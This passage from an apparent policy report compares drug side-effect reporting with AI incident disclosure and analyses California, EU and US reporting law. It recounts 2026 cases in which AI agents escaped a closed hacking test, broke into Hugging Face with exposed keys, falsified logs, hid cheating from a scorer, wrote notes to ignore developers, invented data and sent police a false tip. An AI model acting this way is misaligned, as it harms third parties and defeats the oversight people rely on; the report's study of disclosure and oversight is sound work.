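Reports to the EU's database increased after a 2012 change in the law made it easier for the public to report side effects. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the rise mainly to non-serious reports from people outside the health professions, so it does not necessarily mean that fewer serious cases go unreported. Reports that come directly from patients and health professionals do seem to be better documented than those from manufacturers. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* cites a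 US study in which 86.2% of direct reports included the basic facts, compared with 41.4% of manufacturers' reports.

Searching health records may be the best example of a method that solved a problem reports could not. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build the system that became Sentinel. It uses insurance claims and medical records, which show both the drugs patients received and the illnesses that followed. This makes it possible to detect a common harm, such as a heart attack, even if nobody suspected the drug. The records also show how many people took the drug, which reports do not.

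After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, which people were more likely to report because the drug was new. The FDA searched Sentinel's health records and found no more bleeding than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. A larger 2014 study of older patients found fewer strokes and brain bleeds on dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut. Health records are not conclusive either, because patients who receive different drugs also differ in other ways. The Sentinel Initiative describes its data as a complement to reports and trials.

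### Which lessons carry over to AI

The trigger for reporting is the part of the drug system that would be easiest to apply to AI. A developer could report that an agent had exceeded its limits without working out why, just as a drug company reports a death without deciding what caused it. The drug rules' provision that a report is not an admission of fault would also help, although plaintiffs could still use the facts in the report.

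Roche's case suggests that a duty to report must cover everyone who receives reports of problems. For an AI developer, this includes customer-support contractors, outside testers and the companies that build products on its models. The complaints and bug reports that McGregor calls "incident analogues" closely resemble Genentech's insurance notes. An inspector with the right to read these complaints and bug reports could ask why the developer had reported none of them.

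The statistical tools are harder to transfer to AI. The reporting ratio doesn't need a count of users, but it needs many reports, sorted into the same categories, on comparable products. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025. If a given harm made up 0.5% of them, as liver failure does in the reports on other drugs in the example, there would be about two cases to compare with. A developer may also replace a model before enough reports about it accumulate, whereas cerivastatin stayed the same molecule from its launch until Bayer withdrew it.

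If the only record of a control incident is in the developer's logs, the developer can choose which harms to leave out. In the example, this selective underreporting erased the signal with 21 missing reports.

AI also has no equivalent of the insurance claim, a record outside the company that links a person's use of a product to what happened afterwards. Developers know who used which model, but they seldom learn what happened to those users. Hospitals and police see some of the harm but usually don't know which model was involved, if any. Comparing overlapping sources of reports can give a partial estimate of how much harm goes unreported, but no source yet counts users and harms together.

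For incidents that leave traces in a developer's logs, a regulator could use the method of the studies that Hazell and Shakir collected. It would draw 10,000 agent runs at random, have outside experts read them, and compare the incidents they found with the developer's own register. If the experts found 20 incidents and the register contained 5 of them, the developer would have missed or left out about three-quarters. The estimate would be rough, and rare disasters would probably not appear in the sample. But it would be the first figure for AI comparable to the 94% for medicines. The main obstacle is access to the logs.

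## How have AI developers disclosed their own failures?

Nobody has yet sampled a developer's logs in this way, so the evidence on how candid AI developers are comes from incidents that became public. Five that came to light in 2026 have enough dates to compare. In the table, "noticed" is the first date anyone at the developer appears to have seen the problem, which may be well before its managers understood it.

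| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Public learned | Start to notice | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public websites | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | Unclear | Unclear (11 months in all) |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet from closed tests | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 24 May | Probably 21 June | 4 September | 4 weeks | 11 weeks |
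| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | By 12 October | 2 to 3 months | Up to 3 weeks |

OpenAI spoke up within a day in only one case, and there the victim had already announced the break-in.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models exploited software flaws to escape the closed test environment and, over the weekend of 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for something that would help them pass the test.

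Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, five days after it began, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had already reported it to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access keys. It could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

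OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned odd activity on its internal network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role quickly, on 21 July, but Hugging Face already had the server's name by then, so OpenAI, like Cruise, had little to gain from silence.

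OpenAI (2026) called its first account preliminary, and it filled in the rest over five weeks:

- On 28 July it added that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.
- On 5 August its staff told a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May.
- On 26 August it published the full report, which shows that staff or alarms had picked up signs of trouble three times before the breach.

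On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had asked to study the agents' behaviour, reported that 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They also corrected OpenAI's July claim that the agents were after the test's answers. The agents already knew how to produce those, and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating.

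Much of this was impossible to know on 21 July, two days after the first alert. But OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its security staff had handled a serious compromise of the same internal server on 5 July, and the company should have told the public about it before late August. OpenAI also wrote, misleadingly, in its first account that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI caught the break-in itself, when its alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

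Some facts were still missing after 26 August. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. In a 2 September letter, Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, listed other questions that OpenAI had not answered, including whether it had told any law enforcement or government agency about the breach and how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

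### Three warnings in six weeks

The account of events before the breach is the best public record of an AI incident stalling inside a company. Most of it comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing it.

Agents in a training run began leaving notes for each other on the server on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this and also saw the agents reach the internet from tests that were supposed to be closed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, removed the shared login details and blocked the routes the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the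 internet again on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the event as a server break-in that they could fix by rebuilding the server. The team that had watched agents co-operate in May could have told them that the agents would probably look for another way to co-operate.

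OpenAI did send one prompt report in those weeks. On 6 July, a day after its responders found the problem, it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact. There was no similar practice for reporting agents that exceed their limits, although the activity in May and June fits the federal definition of a control incident well.

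OpenAI's agents had also accessed Hugging Face before July. On 13 May, one looked for a file using an access key that a Hugging Face user had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May, others used six such keys, and one agent set up a small program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July attack. The public learned of it on 26 August, 15 weeks after the first use of a key.

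### What did OpenAI know about the wiki?

Agents in a different OpenAI test, which let them read the web, began writing to DseWiki on 24 May. This German site for software developers had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted roughly 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names. They traded answers to timed questions and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), a moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting pages. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 more edits in a week and saved copies of pages the moderator had not yet deleted.

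The moderator could see the posts but could not tell who was responsible. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts while searching the web for traces of stray agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September, in a story CP24 carried as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

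Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out about the wiki. The wiki's server logs suggest June, because visitors from OpenAI's San Francisco network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters an account that points to August, saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has not confirmed either date. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, noted that the company did not say what it had known, or when, in the statement it posted after the story.

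Both accounts could be right. An engineer may have found the posts and stopped the agents in June, and executives may have heard about it in August, just as one team saw the message board in May without the security leaders learning of it. The logs are not conclusive, because the pause on 22 June could have been the end of a test, and a last burst of edits came on 1 and 2 July. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for someone at OpenAI to visit a dormant German wiki that week.

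OpenAI gave different answers before and after the story appeared. Beforehand, a spokesperson said that the company could not respond properly to a report it had not seen, and that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. Four people had told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider inquiry into such activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. The spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation, but did not address whether other colleagues had resisted a wider inquiry.

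On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki activity. It said it had treated misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, as a research question and reported such findings in research publications. It had seen the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already described, and it said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. This amounts to an admission that OpenAI knew about the activity, since it could not otherwise have classified it.

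The explanation has some merit. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, no US law clearly required a report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* acknowledges that the event doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU's reporting categories. But a research publication doesn't help the person who has to clean up. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. That same week, for example, it had disclosed that its new Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight. Researchers can use a general warning, but the wiki's moderator needed to know whose agents they were.

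OpenAI also had a direct opportunity to disclose the wiki when Casar and other members of Congress asked about the company's security incidents on 10 August. A footnote in OpenAI's 31 August reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. The footnote made the reply incomplete rather than false, but if Reuters' sources are right about the timing, OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki when the company replied. This is the strongest evidence in the 2026 cases that a developer knew about an incident and chose not to disclose it.

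The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether the regulator heard about the wiki before the press did.

### More sites and six more incidents

Within days, volunteers were searching for other places where agents had left messages. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer statistics task, and an FBI crime statistics site that agents queried with other people's access keys. The crime figures were public, so the agents bypassed a limit on automated use but did not steal secrets. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) counted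 at least 14 sites but cautioned that most of the finds were small and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents together, with a procedure for reporting future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
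- During training, a model that OpenAI later released tried to conceal its mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use throwaway email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models uploaded files to public websites in October and January without asking the user.
- Agents used the internal server as a message board across separate training tasks.
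- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite an instruction to use only local files.

OpenAI disclosed all six incidents without any journalist having asked about them. But the disclosure came 12 days after the wiki story, while volunteers were searching the web for more, and OpenAI had already described the message board in August. The oldest incident, the October upload, took about 11 months to reach the public. OpenAI writes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it had observed all six in the previous six months. If that is exact, it found the October upload at least four months after it happened, perhaps when it reviewed old logs after the Hugging Face breach.

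Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can refer a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. If the reviewers overrule an employee, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

If these deadlines had applied in May, the deadline would have fallen on 11 June, twelve business days after 26 May and a month before the breach. Hugging Face would have read that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission. But somebody would have had to refer the case, and the team that saw the message board apparently did not recognise its importance. Complex cases that involve third parties also go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no fixed limit. The wiki and the Hugging Face breach would probably both have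 gone on it, although these are the cases that people outside the company most need to know about. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, which would solve much of this problem if it does so regularly.

The six- and twelve-day limits also depend on when the count starts. If it starts when reviewers assign a case to a track, it excludes the time spent deciding whether there is a case, just as GM's 13-day average excluded its slow deliberations.

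### Anthropic's false tip

In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) adds that the company planned to publish a report on what had happened. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials then met the company's representatives.

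Anthropic told the police within a week or two of detecting the tip, which seems reasonable for a company that had to work out what its model had sent and to whom. But the tip had gone undetected for two to three months before that. This is worrying because a false tip can waste detectives' time or direct them to an innocent person, and nobody could have warned them during those months that a machine had made it up.

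Outsiders would probably never have found this incident, because police forces receive many useless anonymous tips and one more would not have stood out. Outsiders would probably also have missed the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed. To an official, they would have looked like applications that somebody had started and abandoned.

The break-even model predicts that companies will stay silent in such cases, because discovery is unlikely. Anthropic disclosed them anyway. Its managers may have thought disclosure was right, or they may have valued a reputation for openness more than the model allows. They may also have thought discovery was more likely than it looks. A month earlier, Reuters had published the wiki story with help from people who knew what was happening inside OpenAI, which showed that an incident can leak even if no outsider has seen it.

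### Ignorance and silence

The delays in the table have different causes. In the Hugging Face breach and the false tip, most of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew about the incident. Better monitoring would have shortened these delays, but a stricter reporting deadline would not have. In the other two cases with full dates, the message board and the wiki, most of the delay came after staff knew. OpenAI staff had seen the message board within two weeks and probably the wiki within four, but the public did not learn of them for another ten or eleven weeks.

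It would be wrong to count all of those ten or eleven weeks as concealment. OpenAI says the only people who saw the message board did not understand what it meant. This is plausible, and no other source contradicts it, but it comes from the company itself. Knowing silence about the wiki began at some point between 21 June and late August. The evidence for it is good from August onwards and only suggestive before that. A dated internal message about the wiki would settle the matter, as the messages at Cruise did.

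OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because its controls were not good enough to catch them and its models had improved faster than it expected. These causes concern the failures and how the company missed them, but they do not explain why it waited for Reuters after it had found the wiki.

### Why the list cannot rank laboratories

Incident counts are a poor guide to which developer's agents behave worst, because they depend partly on what each developer publishes. Four of the five incidents in the table happened at OpenAI, but 21 of the 24 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a new model's behaviour. The other 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. METR drew its list from public documents and believes most of the incidents happened during real use. Anthropic's larger share mostly reflects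 that it had published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use.

The number of incidents that a developer discloses is the product of four quantities:

disclosed incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share published

Suppose developer A carries out 10 million agent runs and one in 10,000 breaks a limit, causing 1,000 incidents. It checks few of its logs, notices 2% of the incidents and publishes half of those, or 10. Developer B carries out 2 million runs and one in 20,000 breaks a limit, causing 100 incidents. It notices 40% of them and publishes all 40. B's agents break limits half as often as A's and have caused a tenth as many incidents, but B looks worse because it has disclosed four times as many.

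Only the developers know the first quantity, and nobody knows the second or third. A ranking by disclosures would also do damage, because a company could improve its place most easily by looking less carefully for failures or publishing less. METR's collection includes two incidents that companies shared only on condition of anonymity, which suggests that some developers already worry about how people will read such lists.

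Incidents that outsiders find are also a poor basis for ranking developers. About half of the agents on the German wiki gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which made it easy to connect them with OpenAI. If another company's agents had posted under random names, the researchers might have found the posts but been unable to tell whose they were. A developer with no known incidents may have well-behaved agents, or it may have poor monitoring and agents that don't identify their developer.

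Comparing delays is somewhat fairer, since the number of incidents matters less. But companies usually supply the date on which they noticed a problem, just as drug manufacturers supply the dates on which they received reports. OpenAI's ten-week delay over the message board is known only because OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen it in late May. If OpenAI had instead given 5 July as the date of discovery, the delay would have looked like a month.

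## What must a frontier developer report by law?

Developers made most of the 2026 disclosures by choice or after outsiders had found traces of the incidents, not because the law required them. California has required incident reports since 1 January 2026, but its officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach of Hugging Face. The EU's reporting requirement is older and broader, and OpenAI did notify the EU. The US federal government demands reports, but no statute compels developers to provide them.

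### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to, so a start-up that trains such a model with investors' money and has revenue below the threshold faces no fine if it doesn't report.

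An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation sets out to provoke does not count.

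The second and fourth categories depend on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

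These definitions leave out some serious events. If someone stole the weights of a developer's most powerful model, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The act's chapter on employees also counts a theft of weights if it damages property, but the reporting duty does not use that wider definition.

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit applies only to events that fit one of the four categories.

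The act does not define discovery. A developer could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it has established every element of the definition, including how much the event raised the risk of a catastrophe. General Motors' five-day limit had the same weakness, because it began only when the company itself decided that a defect affected safety.

Developers file through an online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The agency must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. A developer's report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A few sentences would be enough, and the developer need not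 identify a cause, list the victims or describe any repairs.

Under SB 53, California's AI law, a developer that learns more after filing a report "may" send an amended one. US road safety rules require a robotaxi company to update its report when it learns something materially new. If Cruise had been reporting under SB 53, the correction it made 31 days late would have been optional, though the law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

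The public will see very little of this, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. If developers report only one or two incidents in a year, it will be hard to write a summary that is both informative and anonymous.

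Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July breach happened inside a company, during a test that involved an unreleased model, and California is more likely to learn of that kind of escape from one of these summaries than from an incident report. But a summary will reveal an escape only if the developer's own assessment discusses it, and only officials who need to know may read the summary.

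### New York and Illinois

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. An event that falls below the threshold in California will therefore fall below it in the other two states, whatever else their laws require.

New York's act differs from California's mainly in its deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. Illinois bills that pass by the end of May take effect the following January unless they name another date, which would give SB 315 the same start date as New York's act.

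Arnold and Llerena also criticise some of the state laws for restricting what officials may do with the assessments of internal use they receive. The federal government has more expertise in matters such as cyberattacks and weapons, but a warning that stays in a state agency in Illinois is of little use to it.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. The first applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the frontier developers. The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The second applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

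Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a form for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. US drug companies have a similar assurance.

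The definition of a serious incident is in the Act itself, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Like California, the EU requires a report only after harm has occurred, but it covers more kinds of harm and sets a lower threshold. Property damage need only be "serious", whereas California requires $1 billion in damage. The EU's broader rule is also vaguer. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or loosely described, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

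The Act's phrase "without undue delay" gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply, fills the gap:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
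| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer following the Code therefore cannot delay its first report until it has finished investigating, as GM did with its ignition switch.

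The Code also covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not in the Act's own list of harms. Companies that signed the Code have therefore promised to report breaches that other companies may be able to leave out. OpenAI signed, but Meta refused and has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models, order them to reduce a risk, and fine them.

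Providers of high-risk systems have a different duty. They must report incidents that arise from the use of their systems to the market surveillance authority of a member state, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the aims as early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers. The Commission planned in 2025 for this duty to apply from August 2026, but that November it proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in many cases to as late as December 2027. These rules don't affect the escapes of 2026, which came from general-purpose models under test, but they would matter if a company built a hiring tool on one of those models and the tool began rejecting applicants illegally.

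### What Washington can require

No federal statute is aimed at frontier developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the general laws that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and the discovery would not matter to investors.

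The investor rule will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public, which Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. But the rule protects investors in a company whose own systems are at risk. If an Anthropic agent broke into someone else's servers, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the rule did not apply, or that the event was too small to be material for a company of its size.

Another federal law, passed in 2022, would require critical infrastructure companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report major cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The rule that would put it into effect was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Even once the rule is in force, the duty to report will fall on the victim of an attack,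 which may not know that an AI developer's agent was responsible.

The White House intervened on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told the government that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

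The demand is broader than any of the state laws because it applies even when nobody has been injured. But it is not a law and sets no penalty, and "immediately" can mean the day an engineer sees an odd log entry or the day the lawyers finish reviewing it. The task force builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Developers that want federal contracts or goodwill may well comply, though they have less reason to if they think nobody will find out. Anthropic had reported the visa applications before anyone demanded it.

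At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to Stan, the White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

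NIST, NSA and CISA released their ten voluntary practices a day later. One is to notify the government, and Hoefer says the guidance opens channels for developers to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance also asks developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. The moderator of the German wiki could have used such a channel if he had known which developer to contact.

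California's act has an unusual provision that can give federal guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. The practices of October 2026 might qualify, though Cal OES would have to find that voluntary recommendations are equivalent to a 15-day reporting duty, which looks doubtful.

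In September, Congress was considering several bills. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care on developers and let the commerce secretary ask for evidence of their precautions. Neither had become law by then. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, still described the federal government as grappling with questions that California had begun to answer (Ziosi et al., 2026).

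### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The incident falls outside three of the four categories that developers must report under California's law. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody died or was hurt. The incident falls outside the catastrophe category only because the damage was far too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

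The deception category has several elements, and the breach has to satisfy all of them.

| Element | Evidence from the breach | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Yes |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents faked parts of their activity logs and looked for ways to hide their cheating | Probably |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents left the closed environment and reached the internet | Yes |
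| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | Probably |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | An unsupervised attack on a real company, with limited damage | Disputed |

When Arnold and Llerena applied this test in July, they were unsure whether the deception element was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to conceal anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The reports of late August removed much of that doubt. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified some of their own logs.

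The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to find out how well the models could hack, so the exclusion appears not to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act expressly excludes this kind of test, but it also notes that the models "were not told to leave the building", which supports the narrower reading.

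The remaining element is the increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of a catastrophe a little, and they think this breach was far from one that kills 50 people. But 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, after several alarms had failed to stop them, which is at least some evidence that the next escape could be worse. The act sets no baseline for judging whether a risk has "materially increased", so the answer depends on who judges, and the developer judges first.

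California's officials concluded that no report was required. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the best evidence of deception. The conclusion may still be right, because the case for the last element remains weak, but it was based on less public evidence than is available now.

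The EU reached a different result. It is arguable whether the breach caused any of the four harms listed in the Act. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach might count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data, though KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The Code of Practice is much clearer because it lists cyberattacks by name. OpenAI found the Hugging Face login details among its agents' files on 20 July, so under the Code its first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

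*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording could exempt a similar event in at least two ways. If the developer has not signed the Code, a break-in would have to fit one of the four harms to be reportable. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and frontier developers do their most dangerous tests on these models. OpenAI described one of the models in the breach as "pre-release", which implies that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

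Federal law would have required nothing. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was a listed company in July, and any duty to notify people about leaked personal data would have fallen first on Hugging Face. The breach fits every part of the agencies' definition of a control incident, since the agents took significant actions nobody had told them to take and defeated the controls OpenAI had set. But the practices were still three months away and would have been voluntary. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. In September a member of Congress was still asking OpenAI which ones.

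| Rule | Binding? | Deadline | Recipient | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Cal OES | No, according to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | State government | Same definition as California |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Act yes, Code for those who sign | 5 days for a cyberattack | AI Office | Yes, and OpenAI reported it |
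| White House demand | No statute behind it | Immediately | Federal government | Would have, but came in October |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Voluntary | The three agencies | Would have, but came in October |

### Should the law wait for an injury?

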